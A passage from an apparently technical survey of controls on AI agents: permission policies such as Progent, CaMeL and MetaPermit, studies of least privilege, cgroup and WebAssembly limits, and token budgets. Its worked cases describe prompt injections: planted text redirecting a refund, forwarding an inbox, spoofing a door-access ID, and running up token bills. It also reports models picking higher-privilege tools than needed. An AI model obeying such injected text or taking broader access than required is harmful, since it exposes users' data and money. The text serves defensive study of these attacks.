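3. If an update seems necessary, the model reads the result and proposes new rules.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions by proof, compares the new rules with the old ones.

The solver compares the set of calls that the old policy *P* allows, *A*(*P*), with the set that the new policy *P*′ allows, *A*(*P*′). If *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), the new policy allows nothing that the old one did not, so the update is a narrowing and Progent applies it automatically. Any other update is an expansion and needs approval from a person or a preset rule. In the example of Alice's email, adding the Slack tool is an expansion. Restricting the tool to the user's own Slack name, which the agent learns a step later, is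 a narrowing. If a hostile email then leads the model to propose a rule that allows forwarding the inbox to a stranger, the solver will classify the update as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

Shi and colleagues found that 39.9% of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against an unprotected agent and 1.0% against one with Progent. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both, the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the low rates reflect how sensibly the model wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had little to check.

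Progent still permits harm done through allowed calls, such as when a web page persuades a shopping agent to prefer one product. The model may also write bad rules. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites one benchmark in which coding agents often left out permissions they needed and included ones they didn't, and another in which models tended to give their sub-agents too much access to files. People also make mistakes when writing policies, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes in discussing Progent's hand-written rules.

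CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the whole plan in advance. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program of tool calls. Another model extracts values from emails and web pages but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks the permissions attached to each piece of data, so a policy can block text in a private file from reaching an outside recipient even if every tool involved is permitted. The research assistant's planner would have to write "search, extract prices, plot, save" before the system opened any page, and text on a page could not add a step.

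A page could still influence the values the steps use. Ji and colleagues tested a case in which a homeowner asks for her daughter to have access to the front door and says the daughter's ID is in a recent message. CaMeL planned correctly, but an attacker's text in the message supplied a different ID, and the attacker got access. A policy that refused IDs taken from messages would prevent this attack, but it would also block the homeowner's request.

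CaMeL's main drawback is that it leaves many tasks unfinished. In *MetaPermit*, Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) cite a completion rate of 77% on AgentDojo from the original work. They also ran CaMeL with two open models on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a set of 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent must adapt to what it finds. Fewer than 0.5% of attacks succeeded with either model, but CaMeL completed only 42% of tasks with one and 26% with the other, compared with about 62% for the unprotected agents. It completed none of the AgentDyn tasks. The models were partly responsible, since many of their programs retrieved the right information but stopped before using it.

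### A judgement at every call

Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, combine broad permission rules with a model that judges individual actions. Nobody has to anticipate each action, and the model can take account of everything that has happened so far. But the model may read the same hostile text as the agent, and it can give different answers for the same call. Adding it also leaves the underlying permissions unchanged. *AuthorityLens* found that a model reviewer in Google's Gemini agent divided authority among more parties without reducing what the system as a whole could do.

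In MetaPermit, a system by Ma and colleagues, a model describes each call by answering five multiple-choice questions, and nine fixed rules use the answers to decide on the call. In their example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500, but her transaction list contains a planted instruction to send the money to Eve.

| Question | Possible answers | Transfer to Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | Yes, no | Yes |
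| Is the user's goal clear? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible | Clear |
| Could the action do irreversible harm or disclose private data? | High risk, low risk | High risk |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | Directly, as a prerequisite, as support, not at all | Directly |
| Does the request justify the arguments? | Yes, no | No |

A rule that denies any call with unjustified arguments blocks the transfer. MetaPermit returns the reason to the agent, which can then pay Bob. In the tests, the same nine rules covered all seven groups of tasks. Rules that named specific payees or websites could not have done this.

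Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, MetaPermit reduced attack success from 26.5% to zero with Qwen3-235B, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 62% to 50%. With MiniMax-M2.7, completion fell from 63% to 54% and no attack led to a malicious call. Most of the lost tasks were in AgentDyn. On AgentDojo alone, the MiniMax agent completed 69.4% of tasks with MetaPermit and 72.0% without it.

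To find out whether the fixed rules helped, Ma and colleagues had the same models judge each call directly. On a smaller sample, the direct judge let through slightly more attacks than MetaPermit. It also completed fewer tasks, with the larger gap on Qwen3-235B (12.8% against 29.3%). They also submitted 50 calls 20 times each. MetaPermit gave the same verdict every time for 42% of the calls, compared with 32% for the direct judge. Its verdicts on the other 58% varied because the model's answers varied, although the rules always treat the same answers in the same way.

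The answers can also be wrong. Ma and colleagues gave the model 95 malicious calls along with text that revealed the rules and told it how to answer. MetaPermit permitted none of the calls, although the model lowered its risk rating in 16.8% of cases. In a few cases, the first two answers also changed. Ma and colleagues argue that retrieved text cannot affect these answers because they depend only on the user's request, but in their implementation one model gives all five answers from a prompt that includes earlier tool results.

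### Limits based on past runs

Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) designed *RATION* to address the damage that a series of permitted calls can do, which a later section discusses. The system combines explicit limits from the request with limits based on earlier runs. A model extracts the explicit limits, such as "send only to this address" or "spend at most $200 per transfer". It also assigns the request to a category, such as scheduling. Records of earlier runs in that category supply a list of usual tools, along with thresholds for total calls, calls that change something, and tokens used. By default, each threshold is the level that 95% of past runs stayed within.

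RATION blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool outside the allowed list. When a run exceeds a threshold, RATION holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and then raises the threshold by half. An agent that keeps trying can therefore get past the threshold, so it works more like a warning than a limit.

Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defences using the same models, which allows a fairer comparison than each system's own results:

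| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 86.0% | 53.7% | 68.3% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 42.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 7.1% | 80.9% | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| RATION | 0.0% | 83.6% | 1.4% | 63.3% |

Progent and CaMeL did worse in this evaluation than in their developers' own tests, and Du and colleagues have an interest in their own system doing well. But Ma and colleagues independently found that CaMeL's performance collapsed in the same way on AgentDyn. Rules that come mainly from the request seem to suit tasks whose steps can be predicted from it.

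RATION had an advantage in these tests because its records came from other tasks in the same benchmark. A company with a new kind of request would have no such records, and RATION's fallback for unfamiliar requests permits every tool. But most of its protection came from the explicit limits, which alone reduced attack success on AgentDyn from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the list of tools reduced it to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds reduced it to 1.4%, though the share of tasks completed under attack fell by about six percentage points.

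All of the defences were weaker on DTap, a larger benchmark in which an automated agent designs the attacks instead of filling in templates. Attacks there succeeded 38.7% of the time without a defence, 31.1% with Progent, 28.4% with CaMeL and 16.5% with RATION. Near-zero rates on AgentDojo therefore poorly predict how these systems would fare against an inventive attacker.

### Models that choose a stronger tool than they need

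A policy usually leaves an agent some choice. If a user has authorized both a calendar reader and a tool that can search the whole workspace, the gateway will admit either one, and the model's choice determines how much data is exposed. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 scenarios to test which tools models pick. The scenarios covered areas such as databases, healthcare and education, and each offered three lower-privilege and three higher-privilege tools. Two models and then human reviewers confirmed that any of the six could complete the task. The lower-privilege tools sometimes returned temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a failed connection.

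Six of the eleven models used a stronger tool than necessary in more than 30% of scenarios. Among the small open models, Qwen3-8B did so in 64.9% and LLaMA-3.1-8B in 55.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10%. Errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 began with a stronger tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to a stronger tool in 13 scenarios after trying one weaker tool and in 35 after trying two.

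Yang and colleagues count those 35 cases as failures because a third weaker tool was still available. Some people would call that too strict, since an engineer might reasonably use a stronger tool after two weaker ones failed. That objection doesn't apply to models that choose the stronger tool first. The scenarios were simulations with at most five turns, so the rates may differ in real deployments with dozens of overlapping tools.

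### Training the preference or enforcing it

Ordinary safety training did not stop agents from using stronger tools than they needed. Yang and colleagues applied a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests, and it greatly reduced harmful behaviour in two models. But unnecessary use of stronger tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Instructions in the prompt helped, but less once the weaker tools began to fail.

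They then trained models to prefer weaker tools. The models first learned from worked examples, then practised in simulated tasks, where they received the most reward for finishing with a weaker tool and the largest penalty for starting with a stronger one. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. One advantage of training is that it influences which permitted tool a model chooses, where a gateway has no grounds to refuse. Another is that nobody has to work out in advance which tool will be enough.

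The remaining 27% is the first argument for enforcement. A trained preference is only a tendency, and Yang and colleagues did not test whether hostile text could overcome it. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential that nobody issued to it, however capable it becomes. Companies gave staff broad permissions by role because nobody could reissue them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can compute the permissions each time. But this program has to interpret the same ambiguous request, and if it grants too little, the agent fails or has to ask for more. People tend to say yes when it asks, and Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of permission prompts.

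Parkinson and colleagues propose to enforce limits outside the model and also show the model how much of its budget each choice uses. Under their scheme, called elastic least privilege, an agent starts with a small baseline of rights. It can borrow more for a limited time, within limits set by its owner, and each loan draws on a budget that refills. A separate ceiling forbids some combinations regardless of the budget. One such combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something outside. Each of these three counts for the rest of the session once the agent has had it, even if the agent gives up the right that provided it.

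The price per minute is roughly the power of the borrowed rights (1 for reading, 3 for writing, 9 for administration) multiplied by a factor that rises as the agent approaches the ceiling. The factor is 1.5 when one of the three dangerous properties is present and 3 when two are. For a coding agent that has read public comments, which count as untrusted text, borrowing the right to read a public project's code costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units per minute. Borrowing the right to write as well adds a second dangerous property, the ability to change something outside, so the price becomes (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units per minute. An agent that takes the price into account will read first, borrow the right to write only once it has a fix, and return it afterwards. In Parkinson and colleagues' worked example, this costs 93 units, compared with 240 for borrowing both rights at the start and keeping them for 20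 minutes.

An agent taken over by an injected instruction may ignore the prices, but the budget still limits how many rights it can hold and for how long, and the ceiling still applies. These guarantees hold only if every credential passes through the issuer and someone has labelled each tool correctly, as SEAgent also requires of its administrators. The ceiling will also block some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public project, unless the owner approves an exception.

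Nobody has yet built or tested the scheme, and the numbers in the example are only illustrative. Parkinson and colleagues suggest comparing agents that see no prices, agents told in their prompt to prefer weaker tools, agents that see prices but have no budget, and agents that see prices and have an enforced budget. If visible prices alone changed the agents' choices, developers could add them to existing systems with little work. If only the enforced budget made a difference, the prices would add little to ordinary enforcement.

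## How are memory and processor time limited?

A plotting program that the planner sends to the code runner could take over the machine's memory and processor time. On Linux, the kernel, the core of the operating system, can limit how much of each the program uses. Every process gets its memory and processor time through the kernel, so a limit set there holds regardless of the language model's input or output.

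### Capping a group of processes

A control group, or cgroup, is a set of processes whose combined resource use the kernel measures and limits. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's official documentation, describes a tree of these groups. Each process belongs to exactly one group, and any process it starts begins in the same group, so a program cannot escape its limit by splitting into several processes. A group inside another group is also subject to the outer group's limits, and nothing done further down the tree can override them.

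| Setting | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
| `memory.high` (soft limit) | Slows the group's processes and tries to free memory, but never kills |
| `memory.max` (hard limit) | Tries to free memory, and kills a process if it cannot |
| `cpu.max` | Pauses the group once it has used its processor time for the current period |
| `pids.max` | Refuses to start more processes |
| `cgroup.freeze` | Stops every process in the group until further notice |
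| `cgroup.kill` | Kills every process in the group |

The kernel can take back processor time at any moment by running a different process. Memory is harder to take back because it holds data that the program may still need. The kernel can discard copies of files that it can read again from disk, or move other data to disk, but both slow the program down. Freezing a group of processes stops it from allocating more memory but doesn't release the memory it already holds.

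Heo recommends the soft limit when another program monitors the group and can grant more memory or end the work. When a group reaches its hard limit, the kernel may by default kill one process and leave the others running. An administrator can make it kill all of the group's processes together so that a job isn't left partly running.

The processor limit caps how fast a group can use processor time, not how much it can use in total. A group allowed 50,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000 gets half of one processor, so an endless loop in that group will run forever at half speed. Stopping the loop requires a limit on either the duration of the whole call or the number of instructions it can execute.

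Heo calls the memory accounting "not completely water-tight". The kernel charges each piece of memory to the group that first used it and leaves the charge there even if the process later moves to another group. If two components use the same file in memory, chance largely determines which one is charged.

### What coding agents use

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much memory and processor time agents need in *AgentCgroup*. They ran the coding agent Claude Code 144 times on software repair tasks, with no resource limits. Each run had its own container, a packaged environment that Linux isolates and whose resources it can cap with a cgroup. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, on Anthropic's servers, for 33 tasks, and GLM-4.7-Flash, on a local graphics processor, for 111 tasks that included the same 33.

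The agent program itself used a steady 185 MB or so of memory. The commands it ran typically raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB in bursts of a second or two. With Haiku, 98.5% of the large bursts occurred during tool calls, which took up 28.5% of the time. The most extreme task, a repair to a medical imaging library, averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average.

The size of a burst depended more on the command than on the tool. Git commands and test runs both went through the same shell tool. Git commands, which manage versions of code, added 13.5 MB on average, while one in twenty test runs with Haiku added more than 518 MB. Peak memory had almost no relationship to the number of conversation rounds. Agents also repeated failing tests, sometimes dozens of times, and in the worst case these retries left 502 MB unreleased.

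The agents averaged 13.2% of one processor core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM, so a shared machine would run out of memory long before it ran out of processor time.

### Setting one limit for the whole container

Suppose an operator with 128 GB of memory wants no agent to fail and reserves 4 GB for each. The machine then has room for 32 agents. If they all behave like the medical imaging task, together they use about 8.4 GB on average, and 93% of the memory sits idle. Most tasks had lower peaks, but the operator does not know in advance which tasks those will be.

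Suppose the operator sets a hard limit of 300 MB, a little above the average. The agent program takes 185 MB, which leaves 115 MB for commands. Git runs within that, but the first large test run hits the limit and the kernel starts killing processes. In Zheng and colleagues' setup, the agent program runs inside the container and holds the conversation so far, so a kill can destroy several minutes of work. Restarting is slow, since startup accounted for 31–48% of task time. The new run may also go differently, since three runs of one task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different repairs.

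A soft limit set near average memory use avoids killing processes, but the kernel cannot distinguish the agent's own 185 MB from the memory used by a test run, so it may slow down both.

A limit does not reserve anything, so operators can also give every container a generous limit and rely on bursts of use not coinciding. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that does this for training and testing agents. One machine holds up to 3,200 containers. Averaged over the cluster, there is about 0.5 GB of memory for each container, although a request in the paper's example code sets a limit of 4 GB. The system has to share and reclaim memory actively because containers keep it long after their processors go idle.

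Killing a container doesn't necessarily lose the agent's context, because many systems keep the conversation in a separate program outside the container. If the kernel kills only the test process, the agent just gets a failed command. When a container runs out of memory, *VenusRL* (2026), a system for training agents, copies the container's memory to another machine and resumes the work there.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* indicates how generous a limit should be. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with a recommended amount of memory for each. With a hard limit at exactly that amount, 5.8% of runs failed because of the infrastructure. This fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and to 0.5% with no limit.

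Tripling the strict limit did not measurably change the share of tasks solved, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit raised the share by 6 percentage points over the strict setting, partly because the model could then install large software packages and run heavy tests. Anthropic recommends reserving a set amount of resources for each run and killing the run only when it reaches a separate, higher limit. Terminal-Bench has since used the same method to set the limits in version 4.0.

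### A control group for each tool call

Zheng and colleagues propose to limit each command separately. Their prototype, AgentCgroup, works as follows:

1. Before running a command, the agent may declare what it expects to need, such as "memory:high" for a test suite or "memory:low" for reading a file.
2. A wrapper around the shell creates a control group for this one command, inside the agent's own group. It sets a soft limit according to the declaration and moves the command in.
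3. If memory runs short, small programs loaded into the kernel delay the lower-priority commands whenever they ask for more. If delays are not enough, the design calls for freezing them.
4. When the command ends, the wrapper records its duration and peak memory and removes the group.
5. If the kernel had to kill the command, or slowed it beyond recovery, the wrapper adds a message to the command's error output. The message gives the peak memory use and suggests a smaller job, so the agent might run half the tests at a time.

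The kernel enforces the limits because it can act faster than an ordinary monitoring program. Such a program needs tens of milliseconds to receive a warning, decide and act, and Zheng and colleagues saw memory grow by as much as 3 GB per second. *MemMux* (2026), a tool for running several coding agents on a laptop, checks them about once a second, so at that rate it could miss 3 GB of growth between checks. Its developers concede that a control group is stronger where available.

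The declarations in step 1 are only advisory. An agent misled by a hostile web page could declare every command "high", but the limit on the agent's whole group would still apply, so the false declarations would mostly take memory from the agent's other commands. The wrapper applies individual limits only to commands that go through the shell. Anything the agent starts another way is subject only to the group limit.

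### Three replayed sessions

Zheng and colleagues tested the kernel part of the design by replaying recorded memory use at 50 times normal speed. Three sessions ran side by side, one with high priority and two with low priority. Their individual memory peaks totaled 1,233 MB.

| Measure | Without AgentCgroup | With AgentCgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions that survived with 1,100 MB available | 2 of 3 (66%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
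| Memory request delay for the high-priority session, 95th percentile, with 1,300 MB available | 70.97 ms | 50.14 ms |

In the second row, the delay that only the slowest 5% of requests exceeded fell by 29%. In the tighter test, the high-priority session took 2.8% longer to finish. The median delay rose by 0.3%, and total completion time fell by 1.1%.

The increase from 66% to 100% reflects a single session. The two low-priority sessions were copies of the same recording, so the test covers only two different tasks. Their memory use peaked at 421 and 406 MB, far below the 4 GB burst that motivated the design. The replay ran at 50 times normal speed, which shortens a two-second burst to 40 milliseconds, and it does not show how long a live agent would wait. The test used no language model, so the declarations and feedback messages remain untested.

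The prototype also needs a modified kernel. In January, *mm* (Zhu, 2026) proposed the necessary hooks to the Linux developers. By May, it was in its seventh version, with a redesigned hook for delaying memory requests, and was still labeled "request for comments".

### When slowing a program down is worse than leaving it alone

In *TenonAgent*, a rival team (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested AgentCgroup by replaying bursts of full-length agent tasks on a virtual machine with 8 GB of memory. AgentCgroup prevented out-of-memory kills, but a batch of scientific data-analysis tasks took 293.4 minutes. The same batch took 43.4 minutes with no controls, including the time spent retrying failed tasks.

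Zhang and colleagues traced the delay to a soft limit of 400 MB on tasks classed as light. A task that loaded a dataset or compiled code needed more than that, so the kernel kept pushing data out of memory and the task kept reading it back from disk. When they raised the limit, the bursts overlapped and tasks were killed again.

Their version of AgentCgroup sorted whole tasks into heavy and light in advance, whereas Zheng and colleagues' design lets the agent declare each command's resource needs and correct itself after feedback. The result is therefore stronger evidence against fixed soft limits than against the full design. Still, this is the only test of realistic length, and it used the same 400 MB soft limit as Zheng and colleagues' own evaluation.

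TenonAgent, Zhang and colleagues' system, finished the batch in 7.9 minutes. It predicts how much memory the next action will need and delays the action until enough is free. While actions run, it withholds processor time from containers whose memory is growing too fast, since a program that is not running cannot allocate more. Between actions, it saves the files of idle containers and shuts those containers down if memory is low. In a separate test with 8 GB of memory, the full system took 1,276 seconds with no kills. It took 1,845 seconds with two kills when run without the shutdowns, and 1,841 seconds with three kills when run without the control on memory growth.

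A container can be shut down safely only if the next step doesn't depend on its running processes. That was true after 93.4% of actions on one set of live coding tasks, but an agent that leaves a database or web server running needs its container to stay up. *ToolSched* (2026) handles such cases by having the agent supply commands that restart whatever it needs. Like TenonAgent, it waits to start a command until there is enough memory, so that commands already running aren't slowed.

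### Counting instructions in WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a format for programs that run inside a confined environment, originally the web browser. The software that runs a WebAssembly program can count the instructions it executes and so limit its total computation, which the kernel's processor limit does not do. If the code runner accepted WebAssembly programs, it could give each plotting program a fixed allowance of instructions.

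Wasmtime, a widely used program for running WebAssembly, can limit a program's running time in two ways, which its documentation describes in *Interrupting Wasm Execution*. With "fuel", the program starts with a set number of units, uses them up as it executes instructions, and stops when they run out. With the same fuel, it always stops at the same place unless something else makes it behave differently, so a developer can reproduce the failure. With "epochs", a clock outside the program advances a counter, and the program stops once the counter reaches a set deadline, so where it stops depends on how fast the machine ran.

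Epochs have less overhead than fuel, slowing the program by around 10%. In *wasmtime / PR #3699*, which introduced epochs, cfallin (2022) explains that the program only has to compare the counter with its deadline at the start of each function and each time a loop repeats, while fuel needs continual bookkeeping. With either method, the operator can end the program or pause it and decide later.

*TrustMee* (2026) describes a system that checks evidence about the state of remote computers. It uses fuel to limit each run of verification code supplied by possible attackers. A caller can still start another run, so *TrustMee* notes that a real deployment may need a separate control on repeated runs. The planner's repeated searches would get past a per-call limit in the same way. Fuel also does not cap memory. A program that relies on ordinary Python packages may need considerable work before it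 runs in WebAssembly.

### Dividing a graphics processor

Models that run locally usually do so on a graphics processor, which has its own memory and its own queue of work. The ordinary cgroup memory limit does not cover that memory. Heo's documentation now includes a separate controller, called dmem, that caps it for each group. Its example uses a driver for Intel hardware. Dmem caps only memory, so sharing the processor's computing units takes other tools, and for NVIDIA's processors the company offers two main ones:

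| | Multi-Process Service (MPS) | Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) |
|---|---|---|
| Division of computing units | Quotas in software | Partitions in hardware |
| Memory and cache | Shared | A separate share for each partition |
| Fault in one program | Can disrupt the others | Stays within its partition |
| Changing the division | Possible while programs run | Only when the affected partitions are idle |

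*Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026) judges MPS unsuitable for sharing between different users because an error in one program can spread to others. MPS could still serve two worker models of the same assistant. MIG is safer for sharing between customers, but it is rigid. *Flex-MIG* (2025) notes that an A100, a common data-centre processor, divides into at most seven partitions, in a few fixed sizes. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) reports that the partitions still share one cache of memory addresses, so some interference remains.

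NVIDIA has since added a more flexible method called Green Contexts, which *ScaleRAN* (2026) uses to change the division of computing units while programs run. A large language model may need one or more whole processors, leaving nothing to divide. Many systems also run one copy of a model that serves all their components. A quota or partition would cap that model server as a whole but wouldn't stop the search worker from taking the planner's share.

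### When the model runs on a remote server

If the planner and search worker use a model on a provider's servers, the local machine does very little of their work. A process sends text and waits for an answer. In *SkillEffect* (2026), a hard memory limit applied to tools running on a laptop but not to the model's memory, which was on a separate server. Zheng and colleagues found that waiting for the model took up 40–45% of task time, and that local memory and processor use stayed low and steady during those waits.

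Local processor time can be a misleading measure of how much computing an agent uses. The agents that used Haiku through the cloud averaged more local processor time than those that ran GLM on the local graphics processor, partly because handling the remote model's responses took work. A limit on local processor time would therefore have restricted the cloud agents more, even though their models ran elsewhere.

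Limits on local resources can miss much of the token use from calls to a remote model. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion on the same tasks, under the same limits on time, memory and processor use. Freezing or killing a local process may not reduce token use much either, since the provider may finish and bill for an answer it has already begun. To limit token use, a system has to count tokens at the point where its calls to the model leave the machine.

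## How are model tokens and spending limited?

Tokens are harder to budget than memory because nobody knows how many a model call will use until it ends. A gateway can count the tokens in a request before sending it, but not those in the answer. Ye and Tan (2026) point out in *Agent Contracts* that a running total can therefore stop the next call, but not the one in progress. A component that gets an error or a useless answer usually tries again, and the provider bills for each attempt. Spent tokens also can't be recovered, whereas a program can release memory when it finishes with it.

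### Paying for the same text again

At each call, the provider bills for everything the model reads, which normally includes the whole conversation so far. When the search worker fetches a web page, the page's text stays in the conversation and the user pays for it again at every later call. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) study this effect in *Persistent Billable State*. If the first prompt has *P* tokens and each tool result adds *T* more, then over *N* calls the model reads a total of

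*N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*

tokens. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens and pages of 1,000, ten calls read 65,000 tokens and a hundred calls read 5.15 million. Ten times as many calls cost almost 80 times as much.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed the pattern by adding 400 useless tokens to tool results in a short document search. When they padded only the first result, each of the three later calls had about 400 extra input tokens. When they padded every result, the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 over those calls.

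Deleting old results saves money but can make the task impossible. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded only twice when a program deleted those results. When the program replaced each result with a short list of facts, they succeeded 10 times with one provider's model and 11 times with another's. On tasks whose results mostly repeated known facts, keeping the full text cost 21–36% more than deleting or compressing it, even with providers' discounts for recently processed text.

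### Two agents and a $47,000 bill

Ye and Tan open with a 2025 case in which two of a system's four agents kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days, at a cost of $47,000. The story comes from GetOnStack, the company that ran the agents, though Ye and Tan cite an article on the website TechStartups. According to ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), GetOnStack told the story while promoting its own platform for preventing such failures. The weekly costs GetOnStack reported were $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400. These add up to $25,658, and ZenML doesn't explain why this is less than $47,000.

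The exact amount is therefore doubtful, but smaller losses of this kind are easy to find. Fortune's *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent* (2026) reports that a chief executive's agent wasted $1,000 in tokens, and *Token Budgets* (2026) lists 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. A simple cap of $100 a day, far above the system's original cost of $127 a week, would have limited the cost of GetOnStack's loop to about $1,100 over 11 days.

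### Attacks that run up the bill

An attacker who controls a tool or web page that an agent uses can cause similar waste. This is a resource-exhaustion attack, which can succeed without stealing anything or changing the agent's answer.

*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the source of an often-cited 658-fold increase in cost. It tested tool servers that drew agents into long series of calls before returning the correct result. Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per query under attack and 87 without it. The 658-fold figure compares output tokens, not money, and is so high partly because the normal answers were so short. The smallest increase across six models and two sets of tasks was 66-fold. The tests ran in a simulator with simple tasks that needed only one tool, so the ratios may differ in real systems.

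The agents usually completed the task despite the attack. Llama-3.3-70B succeeded on 96.2% of one set of tasks when attacked and 98.1% when not, so checking the final answer would rarely have revealed the attack. Models that reviewed the full record of each run flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks.

Zhang and colleagues report an even larger ratio, 14,293, between a session's total input and the input to its first call. The most expensive of the 69 attack sessions they could price cost $3.40, and the most expensive normal session cost $0.025. Attacks at that cost could ruin a service that handles thousands of sessions a day, but for a single user the cost is much less alarming than the ratio.

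Zhou and colleagues limited each answer to 16,384 tokens, but this did not limit total tokens because the agent could always make another call. Caps on tokens or tool calls across the whole session did limit the cost, but the attacks tended to use up whatever the cap allowed.

### Limits on a whole session

Zhang and colleagues propose four limits for the host application, the program that runs the agent and decides what text goes into its next call. They tested three levels of strictness, of which the middle one was:

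| What the host limits | Setting |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | 20,000 per call and 50,000 per session |
| Growth in input from one call to the next | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first prompt if that is at least 2,000 |
| Tool use | 5 turns in a row and 15 calls in total |
| Money spent | $0.10 per session |

Zhang and colleagues replayed 41 recorded attacks, and the limits stopped all of them at every level of strictness. The growth limit stopped most of the attacks and wrongly stopped only 2 of 1,050 normal runs. The limit on tool use was much less accurate. In another test, it interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps. When they changed it to apply only if the input was also growing abnormally, it interrupted none of them, though the spending limit still stopped seven.

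A spending limit can waste money by stopping work that is nearly done. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 workflows with a fixed limit of $0.10, and nine stopped after reaching nine of their ten milestones. When the system instead released up to $0.16 as the host verified progress, 22 workflows finished, up from 13. They acknowledge that the larger budget alone could explain the improvement.

The host checks spending after each call, so the last call can push the total over the limit. In tests with a $0.10 limit, the largest total was $0.105. The excess would be larger with an expensive model that writes long answers.

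It is unclear how many deployed systems have such limits. Zhang and colleagues audited 95 public code repositories for MCP servers and connections and found any of the four limits in only 17, with just one limiting cost. But a tool server is not the natural place for these limits, and the maintainers of MCP's Python toolkit told the researchers that the host application is responsible for controlling what re-enters a model's context. Ye and Tan found that all eight agent-building frameworks they examined offered timeouts, caps on repeated steps and at least partial token limits, but none had a rule for dividing one budget among several agents.

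### The seven parts of an agent contract

Ye and Tan propose that whoever delegates work to an agent should attach a contract that a program can enforce. They write it as *C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ). A contract for the search worker might contain:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| *I*, input | A question about battery prices since 2015 |
| *O*, output | A table with a year, price and source in each row |
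| *S*, skills | Web search and page reading |
| *R*, resources | 20,000 tokens and 12 page fetches |
| *T*, time | Five minutes from the start |
| Φ, success criteria | Prices for at least nine of the years |
| Ψ, termination conditions | Any resource runs out, time expires or the user cancels |

An active contract can end in four ways. The worker can fulfil it by meeting the success criteria within the limits, or violate it by using up a resource first. The contract can also expire when time runs out, or be cancelled. If the success criteria require more than three prices, a worker that returns a table with only three may meet the output specification but does not fulfil the contract.

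If the planner divides its work among several agents, their combined budgets may not exceed its own. For a total budget *B* and agent budgets *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on, the rule is *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … ≤ *B*. Ye and Tan call this a conservation law. Signed delegation similarly prevents a component from passing on more rights than it has, but budgets must also be added up across agents because tokens are used up. Two workers can share the same right to read, but if the planner promises the same 20,000 tokens to both, it has committed 40,000.

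The planner can divide its budget equally, by the expected difficulty of each job, or according to what the workers ask for. Ye and Tan suggest keeping 10–15% in reserve and returning finished workers' unused budget to a common pool. *Agent libOS* counts each component's use against its own budget and that of every component above it, so a helper's tokens also count against the budgets of the search worker and the planner.

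Ye and Tan combine soft and hard enforcement. The prompt includes the agent's remaining budget (soft enforcement), and a monitor outside the agent adds up its use after each action and halts it once it breaks a limit (hard enforcement). Nabi and colleagues' program-repair experiment showed that the prompt alone would not be enough.

### Four experiments with contracts

In the largest of Ye and Tan's experiments, one agent wrote Python programs and another tested them and asked for revisions. Each pair attempted 70 programming problems twice. With a contract, the agents had 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds of revision and regular updates on what remained. Without one, they had no token limit and up to six rounds.

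| | With a contract | Without a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 3,461 | 34,606 |
| Average rounds | 1.71 | 3.00 |
| Problems solved | 52.9% | 60.0% |

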